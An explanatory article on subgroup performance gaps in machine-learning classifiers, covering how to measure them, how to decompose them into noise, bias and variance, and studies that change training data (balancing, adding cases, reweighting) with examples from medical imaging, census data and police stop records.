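# Explaining and repairing performance gaps between groups by changing the training data

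## Performance gaps between groups and the idea of changing the training data

A performance gap is a difference in how well a machine-learning model works for two parts of the population it serves. Most of these models are classifiers, which take a description of a case, such as a chest X-ray or a loan application, and output a label from a fixed list. Developers collect a training set of example cases, usually with the correct labels attached, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit those examples. They then test the model on a test set of labelled cases that were not used in training. Accuracy is the share of test cases that the classifier labels correctly. Because accuracy is an average over the whole test set, it can hide poor results for a subgroup, which is a part of the population defined by an attribute such as sex, ethnicity, hospital or image type.

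In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a chest X-ray model trained on images and radiologists' written reports instead of disease labels. On 666 test images, it detected several conditions at least as well as board-certified radiologists. But on a much larger collection from Boston, it wrongly classified women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients as healthy more often than it did other patients. On Spanish data, its miss rate differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 radiographic findings.

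### Measuring a gap

The score s(g, D) is the accuracy of a classifier trained on training set D, measured on subgroup g's test cases. The performance gap between subgroups A and B is s(A, D) − s(B, D). Worst-group accuracy is the lowest value of s(g, D) over all subgroups.

Researchers who report worst-group accuracy often define groups by both attribute and true label, as in *Mind the GAP* (2024), so that ill women and healthy women count as separate groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) also forms four groups for each attribute this way, takes the lowest of the four accuracies, and averages the results over attributes. The lowest accuracy among these four groups can never be higher than the lowest among the two groups defined by attribute alone, so worst-group figures from different papers are not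 always comparable.

Two further measures come from the literature on fairness:

- Statistical parity holds when the classifier gives a positive decision to the same share of each subgroup.
- Equal opportunity holds when, among people whose true label is positive, the classifier recognises the same share in each subgroup.

Neither compares accuracies. Statistical parity compares decisions, regardless of whether they are right. Suppose the subgroups' base rates, the shares who would repay a loan, are 50% and 30%. A perfect classifier is 100% accurate for both subgroups but violates statistical parity by 20 percentage points. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) made this objection when it proposed equal opportunity as an alternative. It also described the reverse case, in which a lender satisfies parity by accepting qualified applicants from one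 subgroup and unqualified applicants from the other. This may happen unintentionally if the lender has little training data on the second subgroup.

Equal opportunity covers only missed positives, as do the missed-disease rates that Yang and colleagues compared. If a retrained classifier raises more false alarms in subgroup B, its accuracy there falls but its equal-opportunity score doesn't change. Raising worst-group accuracy can also worsen another measure. On representative datasets in *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark study, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. A claim that a change to the data "reduced the gap" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which measure the gap is in.

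A gap in accuracy can exist even when nothing went wrong in training. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor will generally score differently on subgroups whose cases are distributed differently. If the available measurements are enough to diagnose nearly every patient in group A but leave the diagnosis uncertain for many patients in group B, a gap will remain no matter how good the training data are.

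### Changing the data and training again

A data intervention is a deliberate change to the training set, from D to some other set D′. The main kinds are:

- adding examples, whether from one subgroup or from a whole new source such as another hospital;
- removing examples, for instance ones that seem mislabelled;
- reweighting, so that some examples count for more during training;
- relabelling, which changes the answer attached to an example;
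- editing, which changes the description of the case itself, such as a person's recorded marital status.

The retraining effect on subgroup g is the change in its score when the same training procedure runs on the changed data:

retraining effect on g = s(g, D′) − s(g, D)

The type of model, the training procedure and the test set stay the same. The effect on the gap is the retraining effect on A minus the retraining effect on B. Any other score can replace accuracy in the formula. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a case study of intensive-care data, reports such effects as changes in each subgroup's test accuracy after a data source is added. *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same comparison with a fairness measure as the score. Its system, Gopher, looks for subsets of the training data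 whose removal would make a classifier less biased.

Balancing is probably the simplest way to change how much a subgroup counts in training. *Interventions*, a set of course notes (Wong, 2022), describes two methods. One takes random subsets so that all groups have the same size, and the other keeps every example but weights the groups so that each counts equally. Both require a record of which group each example belongs to. Balancing the classes (the labels) doesn't require this record, but a dataset with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients may still include too few ill women.

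*Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) reviews 79 papers on data-level work on fairness, of which 41 are primary studies and 38 are surveys. Thirty-five of the primary studies rework existing data by cleaning, relabelling, reweighting, resampling or generating synthetic cases. Only six concern acquiring new data, and none combines the two. Within the larger group, 23 studies remove or give less weight to harmful examples, while 13 deal with label quality. The total of 79 surely undercounts the relevant work. Every search string required a word beginning with "fair", which would tend to miss research on robustness or subpopulation shift, and the Gopher paper is not among the 41 primary studies. The imbalance between reworking and acquiring data is more informative than the total. Deck and colleagues point out that case studies usually train on all the data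 available, and that only systematically withholding or acquiring data can show whether more of it would help.

### Explaining a gap and repairing it

Repairing a performance gap means finding a change that shrinks it, while explaining the gap means identifying what produced it. Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024) separate the two in *On Explaining Unfairness*, their overview of the literature, with one category for explanations that identify the causes of unfairness and another for explanations that help in designing a remedy. Changing the training data can serve both purposes, which makes it attractive but also a persistent source of confusion. A developer who adds examples from subgroup B and sees the gap shrink has found a repair, but hasn't shown that a shortage of such examples caused the gap, since almost any extra data might have helped.

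The more familiar kind of explanation is feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature (such as age or a patch of an image) contributes to a trained model's output, without changing the model. It often uses Shapley values, a method borrowed from game theory. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) contrasts feature attribution with data attribution, which scores training examples instead. Feature attribution can show that a classifier relies on marital status, but Pradhan and colleagues criticize it for not tracing that reliance back to the training data.

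### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A training set holds 900 cases from subgroup A and 100 from subgroup B, matching their shares of the population. The classifier reaches 92% accuracy on A and 80% on B, a gap of 12 points. Its developers try three changes to the training data, applying each one separately to the original set and then retraining.

| Training set | Cases from A | Cases from B | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Gap |
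|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 100 | 92% | 80% | 12 points |
| Add 200 cases from B | 900 | 300 | 92% | 86% | 6 points |
| Add 200 random cases | 1,080 | 120 | 93% | 81% | 12 points |
| Drop 800 cases from A | 100 | 100 | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

Adding 200 cases from B has a retraining effect of +6 points on B and none on A, which halves the gap. This result alone does not show whether B needed more cases of its own or the classifier simply needed more data. The control instead adds 200 cases drawn at random from the whole population, about 180 from A and 20 from B, for the same total of 1,200 training cases. Both subgroups gain 1 point, so the gap does not change. Of B's 6-point improvement, 5 points therefore come from choosing cases from B rather than at random, and 1 point comes from having more data.

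The control does not separate the effect of B's number of cases from the effect of its allocation, the share of a fixed-size training set that comes from a given subgroup. The targeted addition gives B both more cases than the random one does (300 against 120) and a larger allocation (25% against 10%). Cutting A to 300 cases while keeping B's original 100 would raise B's allocation to 25% without adding cases from B, which would help to distinguish the two effects.

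Dropping 800 of A's cases, which is balancing by subsampling, closes the gap by lowering A's accuracy by 12 points. Judged by the gap alone, it is the best of the changes, but nobody in B is better off, and since nine in ten people belong to A, accuracy over the whole population falls from 90.8% to 80%. This is levelling down, a term Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* for equality achieved by making every group worse off, or by bringing the better-served group down to the level of the others. They object to cases where the loss to one group does nothing to help the other. In cancer screening, such a loss means more missed cancers with no gain to anyone, and they argue that levelling down can rarely be justified in practice.

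The gap measures only the difference between the groups' scores, so it favours discarding cases from A, the worse repair, over adding cases from B. Worst-group accuracy is a better measure here, because it rises from 80% to 86% when the developers add cases from B and stays at 80% when they discard cases from A. But it does not reflect A's loss of 12 points, so it seems safest to report each subgroup's score before and after the change, along with the gap.

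### Chance variation in subgroup scores

Real results are never as clean as those in the table. A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different accuracy. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model testing, gives it as

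standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of test cases. If the test set holds 200 cases from subgroup B and the classifier gets 80% of them right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from about 74.5% to 85.5%. The 1-point gain from the random cases is far too small to detect with such a test set. To halve the standard error, the developers would need four times as many cases.

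The smaller subgroup usually limits how precisely a gap can be measured. With 1,800 test cases from A at 92%, the standard error for A is only 0.6 points, but the standard error of the gap is 2.9, almost the same as B's own. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark collection, tripled one test set to measure worst-group accuracy more precisely, merged some demographic groups, and left out one that had too few cases. The same arithmetic applies to published gaps. Yang and colleagues' largest difference between women and men in missed disease, 24.1 points for "multiple nodules", is based on 102 images. If those images split about evenly between the sexes, the standard error is between 6 and 10 points, which is hard to reconcile with the published interval of 22.5 to 26.0.

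Test cases that come in clusters, such as several X-rays of one patient, carry less information than the same number of independent cases. Miller found that accounting for clusters could triple the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

Paired comparison recovers some of the lost precision without requiring more test cases. The original and the retrained classifier face the same test cases and will agree on most of them, so the developers can look at the cases where the two differ. B's improvement from 80% to 86% is a rise from 160 correct answers to 172. Treating the two scores as independent gives their difference a standard error of 3.7 points and a 95% interval from −1.3 to +13.3, which includes zero. If the retrained classifier corrects 16 of the old errors and makes 4 new ones, the paired difference has a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% interval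 from +1.7 to +10.3. Miller recommends pairing wherever practicable, as does *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025). Pairing works for measuring the effect of retraining on one subgroup, but not for measuring the gap between A and B within a single model, because the test cases from the two groups are different people.

Randomness in training also affects the measured gap between groups, and a bigger test set cannot remove it. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained the same small neural network 50 times on the same US income data. Overall performance hardly varied, but the gap in error rates between women and men varied widely. Most of this variation came from the random order of the training examples. Changing only the order still produced a wide spread, while changing only the starting weights made little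 difference. The order matters because predictions for under-represented groups shift more easily from one stage of training to the next. Ganesh and colleagues could steer the gap by choosing the order for one pass through the data, with little change in overall performance.

This complicates measuring the effect of retraining, since adding or removing examples also changes the order in which the rest arrive, even with a fixed random seed. Developers should therefore train several times on D and several times on D′, compare the averages, and check how much the results vary between runs on identical data. If the intervention adds randomly chosen cases, as in the worked example, they should also draw new cases for each run, because one draw of 200 may be more useful than another.

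## What a gap can consist of and which repair each part calls for

Adding cases from a badly served subgroup helps only if a shortage of such cases is part of the trouble. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a subgroup's error into parts that respond to different repairs:

- Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the features on record.
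- Bias is the error that the training procedure makes consistently, whichever training set it receives. (The word has its statistical meaning here and does not imply prejudice.)
- Variance is the error that comes from having drawn one particular training set, when another of the same size would have led to somewhat different predictions.

### Deriving the split

The derivation is simplest for squared error, with a model that outputs a predicted risk between 0 and 1 for an outcome Y that is either 0 or 1. For a person with given features, let r be the true risk, meaning the share of positive outcomes among people in the same subgroup with the same features. Let f be the risk that the model predicts after training on one training set, and m the average of f over all the training sets of that size that the developers might have drawn. Then

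Y − f = (Y − r) + (r − m) + (m − f)

Now square both sides and average over outcomes and training sets. The cross terms vanish, because Y − r averages to zero over outcomes, m − f averages to zero over training sets, and the outcome of a new case does not depend on the training set. What remains is

expected squared error = r(1 − r) + (r − m)² + average of (m − f)²

These terms are the noise, the bias and the variance, in that order. Averaging each over the members of a subgroup gives the subgroup's own noise, bias and variance, so the gap splits in the same way:

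gap in expected error = difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance

The differences can have opposite signs, so two subgroups with equal error may still have different problems.

Accuracy needs more care. Suppose that, for people with given features, the best answer is wrong for a share N of them, and that a share q of training sets lead the classifier to that best answer. The classifier errs when it gives the best answer and that answer is wrong, or when it gives the other answer and the best one was right:

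expected error = qN + (1 − q)(1 − N) = (2q − 1)N + (1 − q)

If q is above one half, most training sets lead to the best answer, so the bias is 0, the variance is 1 − q, and the noise is multiplied by 2q − 1. If q is below one half, most training sets lead to the wrong answer, so the bias is 1. The variance, now q, is then subtracted, because the classifier gives the best answer only when it departs from its usual one. In this case, more data of the same kind can lower a subgroup's accuracy by making the classifier give the wrong answer more consistently. Chen and colleagues prove this decomposition into bias, variance, and noise for squared error, accuracy, and the rates of false negatives and false positives.

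### A gap that more data cannot close

Suppose half of subgroup A has a true risk of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, while the two halves of subgroup B have risks of 0.6 and 0.4. Both subgroups have a base rate of 50%, and the features show which half each person belongs to. A perfect risk model outputs these four numbers. If the classifier predicts positive whenever the risk is above 0.5, it labels 90% of A and 60% of B correctly. Adding rows with the same features will not change these accuracies, since the predicted risks are already correct.

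A real training set would add some variance. Suppose that for each half of a subgroup, the classifier predicts the more common label among 11 training cases. In A it almost always picks the best label. In B it does so about 75% of the time, so its expected accuracy is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40%, or 55%. Collecting more cases from B could therefore raise its accuracy by up to 5 points, which would still leave a gap of 30 points.

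More data can reduce B's error by only 5 points, from 45% to 40%, but the accuracy formula could lead a developer to expect a reduction of 25. With N = 0.4 and q = 0.75, the formula splits the error into 20 points of noise and 25 of variance, but the noise rises to 40 points once the classifier gives the best answer every time. With squared error, the variance is exactly the amount that more data can remove. If the predicted risk is the share of positives among the 11 cases, the noise is 0.24 and the variance is 0.24/11, or about 0.02.

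A new feature could raise accuracy much more. Suppose it divides B's higher-risk half equally into people with risks of 0.9 and 0.3, and the lower-risk half equally into people with risks of 0.7 and 0.1. The average risk in each half stays the same, but the best classifier now labels 80% of B correctly.

### Matching the repair to the part

A difference in variance can come from unequal subgroup sizes, or from features that vary more widely in one subgroup, when the model is flexible. The repair is to add more cases from the subgroup with the higher variance. Developers can measure variance fairly directly by retraining on many resampled versions of the data and counting how often the predictions change. Measured variance is better evidence of a data shortage than a subgroup's size or low score. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that some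 small subgroups and some badly served ones gained almost nothing from a larger share of the data. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* describes a similar mismatch between the usual advice to collect more data and what works in practice.

A difference in bias suggests that the model is too rigid to fit both subgroups. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relationship may be accurate where most of A's cases lie and inaccurate where B's lie. The repair is a more flexible model. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) point out in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* that when one rigid model has to serve subgroups with different patterns, ordinary training favours the majority. Raising B's share of the data can then narrow the gap, but partly by increasing A's error.

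Only new information, from additional variables or better measurements of existing ones, reduces noise. Petersen and colleagues give medical reasons why noise may differ between subgroups. Breast tissue hides part of the chest in X-rays, and hormone levels, which matter for many diagnoses, fluctuate more in women and may be missing from the data. They cite a chest X-ray study in which models trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some conditions, including collapsed lung. Underrepresentation can affect bias and variance but not noise, so performance may still differ between groups that are equally represented in the training data.

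Measurement error can create a performance gap between subgroups even when the error is equally large in both. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) analyses a case where random error in a feature flattens the fitted line. This pulls predictions towards the population average, making them least accurate for a subgroup far from that average.

Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs between subgroups, no model can close the gap unless it uses new information or has more bias or variance than the best possible predictor. Methods that force equal error rates in this situation do so by raising the error rate for the subgroup whose cases are easier.

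What counts as noise depends on what someone has measured, so it need not be permanent. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves more generally that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on the kind of data one can acquire. Young constructs a case in which the standard measure classes all the uncertainty as the kind that data should remove, yet no amount of training data reduces it.

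Noise is hard to tell from bias in practice because both are defined relative to the best possible predictor, which developers hardly ever have, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) also notes. Chen and colleagues partly get around this by comparing two models trained for the same task. The noise is the same for both, so once developers have estimated each model's variance, any remaining difference between the models' gaps must come from bias. This is exact for squared error but only approximate for accuracy, because the factor 2q − 1 differs between models.

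### Forecasting the value of more data

To judge whether more data would narrow a gap, Chen and colleagues used learning curves, which plot error against the number of training cases n. They assumed that each subgroup's error eventually follows a power law,

error(n) = αn^(−β) + δ

where the first term shrinks as n grows and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. They trained on samples of increasing size, fitted curves for the subgroups and extrapolated. Since δ contains both the noise and whatever bias more data cannot remove, a difference in δ calls for better features or a richer model, without showing which.

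Their first case was the Adult dataset of 32,561 US census records, where a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. It missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women, and it wrongly predicted high earnings for 11.1% of the other men and 3.3% of the other women. Growing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 rows cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%. The fitted curves predict that, with unlimited data, this gap would be about 4 points and the gap in false alarms about 8. The false-alarm gap was already 7.8 points, so on this forecast more rows would not narrow it. The forecast for missed high earners is less certain, because the margins on the two rates are ±2.6 and ±6.4 points, and the whole 6-point gap could be due to chance.

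Chen and colleagues also looked for subgroups where a new variable might help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. They suggest that the available features may explain managers' salaries better for men than for women, in which case finer job categories could reduce the gap.

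The second case used clinical notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to produce a risk, predicted death in hospital from word frequencies. Error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4% of the patients, and some gaps between ethnic groups narrowed as the training set grew. For cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and flat learning curves suggested that more data of the same kind would not help, so Chen and colleagues recommended collecting laboratory results and fuller histories. The flat curves only partly support this advice, because a model that counts words may also be too simple to use what the notes already contain.

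In the third case, a random forest predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews on Goodreads, of which 18% were of books by women. The squared error was 0.224 for men's books and 0.358 for women's. The fitted values of δ were 0.0011 and 0.0013, from which Chen and colleagues inferred that noise contributed almost nothing to the gap and that more reviews of women's books might eliminate it. Those limits are hard to believe, because a squared error of 0.001 means predicting a rating to within about 0.03 stars, and the model's typical error was around half a star. A direct experiment gives better evidence that more reviews could help. Chen and colleagues held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and increased the number for women's books from a tenth of that to the full 1,939. With a linear regression, the error for women's books fell far below the error for men's.

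Chen and colleagues warn that δ is hard to estimate because the shrinking term dominates at realistic sample sizes. Alloula and colleagues tried power laws for subgroups' shares of the training data and found the fits unstable. The assumed shape may also be wrong. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, disputes an earlier finding that the large majority of curves fall steadily with diminishing returns. Even if both subgroups follow perfect power laws, their curves can cross twice, so a gap that shrinks as data grow may later reopen in the other direction. Extrapolation seems good enough to suggest which kind of repair to try first, but too weak to establish that a gap is permanent.

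### When a difference between subgroups explains the gap

Pfohl and colleagues point out that a gap can remain even with the best possible model for each subgroup, one that outputs the true risk given a person's features and subgroup. In the example above, A's risks lie near 0 and 1 while B's lie near one half, and this difference alone produces the 30-point gap.

They also give a precise condition under which a control variable V, such as age, "explains" a gap. Among people with the same value of V, the predicted risk and the outcome must have the same joint distribution in every subgroup:

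P(predicted risk, outcome | V, subgroup) = P(predicted risk, outcome | V)

If the condition holds, giving all subgroups the same mix of V makes their average performance equal. For example, if a classifier works equally well for both subgroups at any given age, but one subgroup is older, then age explains the gap.

Which variable can explain the gap depends on how the subgroups differ. If they differ only in their mix of features, and the same features carry the same risk in every subgroup, the features explain the gap. If they differ only in their base rates, and positive cases look alike in every subgroup, the outcome explains it. Both results assume that the model does not use subgroup membership as an input. In the other situations that Pfohl and colleagues study, neither the features nor the outcome is enough to explain the gap. For the best possible subgroup models, though, the distribution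 of predicted risk always explains it.

To check a candidate V, they compare each subgroup with a reweighted version of the whole population. Each person's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with their value of V belongs to the subgroup, which a separate model estimates. The reweighted population then has the subgroup's mix of V. The test statistic is

T = subgroup's average performance − reweighted population's average performance

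If T is clearly different from zero, V does not explain the subgroup's result. If T is close to zero, V may explain it.

But an explained gap can still be repairable. If V is the full set of features and the same features carry the same risk in every subgroup, even a terrible model passes the check. Suppose B contains many cases of a rare type, and the classifier does badly on that type because the training data had few examples of it. The mix of features explains the gap and T is zero, yet more examples of the rare type would help. Pfohl and colleagues themselves warn that the check cannot separate errors due to poor fit from errors that the best model would also make.

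They applied the method to Californian census data, with subgroups defined by race and ethnicity. One task, ACSIncome, was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000. The other, ACSPublicCoverage, was to predict whether a person aged 65 or under with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance. On the income task, differences in features accounted for more of the performance differences, and adding subgroup membership as an input improved predictions only slightly. On the insurance task, differences in features generally did not explain the performance differences, and adding subgroup membership improved predictions for nearly every subgroup.

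The insurance result suggests that people with the same recorded features but different ethnicity have different chances of being insured. A model without access to ethnicity has to average their chances, which is bias under Chen and colleagues' definitions. Adding more rows would not remove this bias, but adding the subgroup as a feature would help, as would recording the factors ethnicity stands in for. New features would help less on the income task, where it is more useful to check whether the model fits each kind of case as well as it could.

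### The stop-and-frisk test

*WILDS* directly tests whether a badly served subgroup lacks data, using records of New York police stops from 2009 to 2012 in which officers suspected a pedestrian of carrying a weapon. A logistic regression used details on the officer's form, such as the reason for the stop, to predict whether the pedestrian had a weapon. The measure was precision, the share of predicted weapon carriers who had a weapon, with the threshold set to find 60% of all the weapons in the test data.

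Precision was lowest for Black pedestrians and, among the boroughs, for the Bronx. The researchers therefore trained a model on each of these subgroups alone and compared it with a model trained on the same number of stops from the whole city.

| Training data | Number of stops | Precision on the badly served subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Black pedestrians only | 155,929 | 13.1% |
| All pedestrians | 155,929 | 13.5% |
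| Bronx only | 69,129 | 7.4% |
| All boroughs | 69,129 | 7.5% |

Precision for White pedestrians was about 36% with either of the first two training sets. *WILDS* concludes that the gaps did not come from a shortage of data. It interprets the gaps as a sign that the data are noisier for some subgroups, possibly because of biased policing, and suggests that more features might be necessary.

There is strong evidence that scarce data does not explain the gap. Black pedestrians accounted for 64% of the available training stops, so the mixed sample already included about 100,000 of their stops. The Bronx comparison makes a larger change to the data, increasing the number of Bronx stops from roughly 20,000 to 69,000, with the same result. Noise could still explain the gap, but so could other causes.

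Much of the gap could come from using precision as the measure, because precision depends heavily on the base rate. According to *WILDS*, among people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon, Black people were one-fifth as likely as White people to have one. If two subgroups have base rates of 10% and 2%, a classifier that finds 60% of the weapons and wrongly flags 15% of the unarmed people in each has a precision of 31% in the first and 8% in the second, despite identical error rates. Chen and colleagues also did not prove their split for precision. The second subgroup could even have the higher accuracy, since a rule that never predicts a weapon is right for 98% of it and 90% of the first. The true difference in base rates may be smaller. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), which uses a different set of stops, estimates 2.7% for White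 and 1.5% for Black pedestrians.

The threshold also matters, because it fixes the share of weapons found in the whole test set, not in each subgroup. A retrained model could find more of the weapons carried by Black pedestrians at the same precision, and the comparison would not show the improvement.

The retraining would also leave the bias in place, because a logistic regression cannot represent combinations of features unless someone adds them by hand, whichever pedestrians it trains on. A more flexible model trained on the same stops would have been a useful control.

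The records may also contribute to the gap. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) restricts its analysis of weapon possession to stops in which officers frisked the person, because only those stops show whether the person had a weapon. If the *WILDS* data count unfrisked people as unarmed, some labels are wrong, and Petersen and colleagues point out that systematic label errors cannot be detected when the test set shares them. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) adds that stop records contain nothing about people whom the police did not stop. If officers stopped Black pedestrians on weaker grounds, those stops would yield fewer weapons whatever data the model was trained on. The training stops all date from 2009 and 2010 and the test stops from 2011 and 2012, so a change in police practice between the two periods could have limited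 every version of the model.

Some of these explanations are compatible with noise, which may well be part of the answer. "Furtive movements", one of the reasons officers could record, is correlated with race but predicts weapons poorly, according to *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias*. To show that noise is the cause, though, someone would have to add informative features and see precision rise for the badly served subgroups.

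The test is also limited because training on one subgroup alone is feasible only when that subgroup is plentiful, which is when scarcity is least likely to be the problem. *WILDS* could not repeat the test on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, because comments mentioning Black people made up less than 4% of the training data, too few to train a good classifier on their own.

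## Experiments that change each group's share of the training data

If a model does badly on a subgroup because its training data included too few cases from that subgroup, increasing the subgroup's share of the data should help. To test this, researchers vary the share while keeping the training set the same size, and retrain the model each time. Any improvement must then come from the mix of cases, not from a larger training set. But if there are two subgroups, A and B, each added B case replaces an A case, so the experiment measures how much more a B case improves the model than an A case does.

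A subgroup's share of the training data can affect its accuracy without explaining most of the gap. Suppose accuracy on group B rises from 78% to 82% as its share goes from 0% to 100%, while accuracy on group A stays at 90%. Increasing B's share raises its accuracy by 4 points, but at least 8 points of the gap have some other source.

### A formula for group size and total size

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, extended the learning curves that Chen and colleagues had used. In their formula, a subgroup's expected error depends on its own number of training cases, n_g, and on the total number, n:

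error on g ≈ σ²n_g^(−p) + τ²n^(−q) + δ

The first term is error that only the subgroup's own cases can reduce, the second is error that any case can reduce, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If developers train a separate classifier for each subgroup, τ is zero, because each classifier uses only its own subgroup's data. If group membership has nothing to do with the task, σ is zero and a case from any subgroup is equally useful. Most tasks fall in between. For example, two subgroups may have the same relation between features and outcome but different baselines. Cases from both subgroups then help to estimate the relation, but only a subgroup's own cases help to estimate its baseline.

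When n is fixed, allocation affects only the first term. A flat curve therefore suggests that σ is close to zero, not that the subgroup has enough data. The second term may still be large, in which case more data would help regardless of which group it came from.

Rolf and colleagues also derived the allocation that minimises average error over the whole population. If the exponents are the same for every subgroup, each subgroup's best share of the training set is proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ is its share of the population. With p = 1, the best share for a subgroup that makes up 10% of the population is √0.1/(√0.1 + √0.9), or 25%, if σ is the same for everyone, and 40% if its σ² is four times the majority's. So even a developer who cares only about average accuracy has reason to over-represent a minority. The best share does not depend on δ, though, so a subgroup should not get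 a larger share because noise makes its outcomes hard to predict.

Rolf and colleagues then varied the allocation on five datasets: pictures of animals and vehicles, skin lesions, Goodreads reviews, online course records and the Adult census data. Average error changed little over a wide middle range of allocations, but error for individual subgroups often changed considerably. On the skin images, average error rose sharply only when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20% of the training set. Developers therefore have some room to favour a badly served subgroup without raising average error much. Reweighting a badly allocated training set helped less than starting with a good allocation. Reweighting made little difference to the random forests and raised error on the Goodreads reviews.

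The formula followed the overall trends, but its fitted parameters were unstable. In one test, Rolf and colleagues fitted it to a pilot sample of 5,000 reviews and used the result to choose the mix of two genres in a new training set of 40,000. On average, the chosen mixes reduced the higher of the two genres' errors more than equal or proportional shares did. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

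The formula also implies that extra data never hurt, whatever their source. The skin images came from several studies, so Rolf and colleagues removed one study at a time and retrained the model. It usually got worse on the removed study. But removing the largest study, which supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, raised the AUROC on the others from 0.890 to 0.905. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Every image in the largest study showed a benign lesion, so including it may have hurt partly by distorting the base rate.

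### Simple balancing and more complex methods

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) asked whether developers need anything more elaborate than balancing. They used four benchmarks in which an attribute is correlated with the label, and defined each group by a combination of the two. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A classifier can therefore score well by assuming that men are not blond, while failing on the few who are. Waterbirds contains images of land and water birds pasted onto matching or mismatched backgrounds. In MultiNLI, the task is to identify how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. CivilComments is the toxicity dataset from *WILDS*.

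The main alternative to balancing was group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which continually shifts weight during training towards the group with the highest current error. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
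| Subsampling groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, so subsampling all four groups to that size leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. Worst-group accuracy still rose by 3.6 points. The models had already learned general visual features from a large image collection, which is probably why so few examples were enough.

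MultiNLI is the exception. Negation words appear in only about 7% of its sentence pairs, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing it discards too much data to remove a fairly mild correlation. All the methods needed group labels in the validation set, the separate data used to choose a model's settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

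Balancing the subgroups in CelebA mainly removes the correlation between sex and hair colour, since half of each sex is blond afterwards. It barely changes the share of women, who already make up 58% of the training images. The experiments therefore show the value of breaking a misleading correlation. They are often cited in favour of equal representation, but they provide little evidence about whether a subgroup needs more cases.

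### Chest X-rays and CT scans

Later medical studies varied the shares directly, with less encouraging results. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, trained chest X-ray classifiers on sets of equal size containing 0%, 50% or 100% women. They used two large American collections, NIH ChestX-ray8 and CheXpert, took one image per patient, and repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data. For most combinations of disease and dataset, the classifiers did not perform better on whichever sex supplied most of the training images. They should have done so if unequal representation were the only cause of the gap.

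Collapsed lung is the clearest case. At every ratio, the classifiers did better on men in the NIH images, even when trained only on women, and better on women in CheXpert. A fixed physical difference between the sexes should push the gap in the same direction in both collections, so the reversal counts against the breast-tissue explanation that Petersen and colleagues gave. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024), in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, offer the same explanation but note that the results of Weng and colleagues challenge it. Weng and colleagues also tested the explanation by cropping the lower two-fifths of every image, which removed the breasts, and the gap remained. But cropping also removes part of the lungs, so the reversal is probably better evidence against the explanation.

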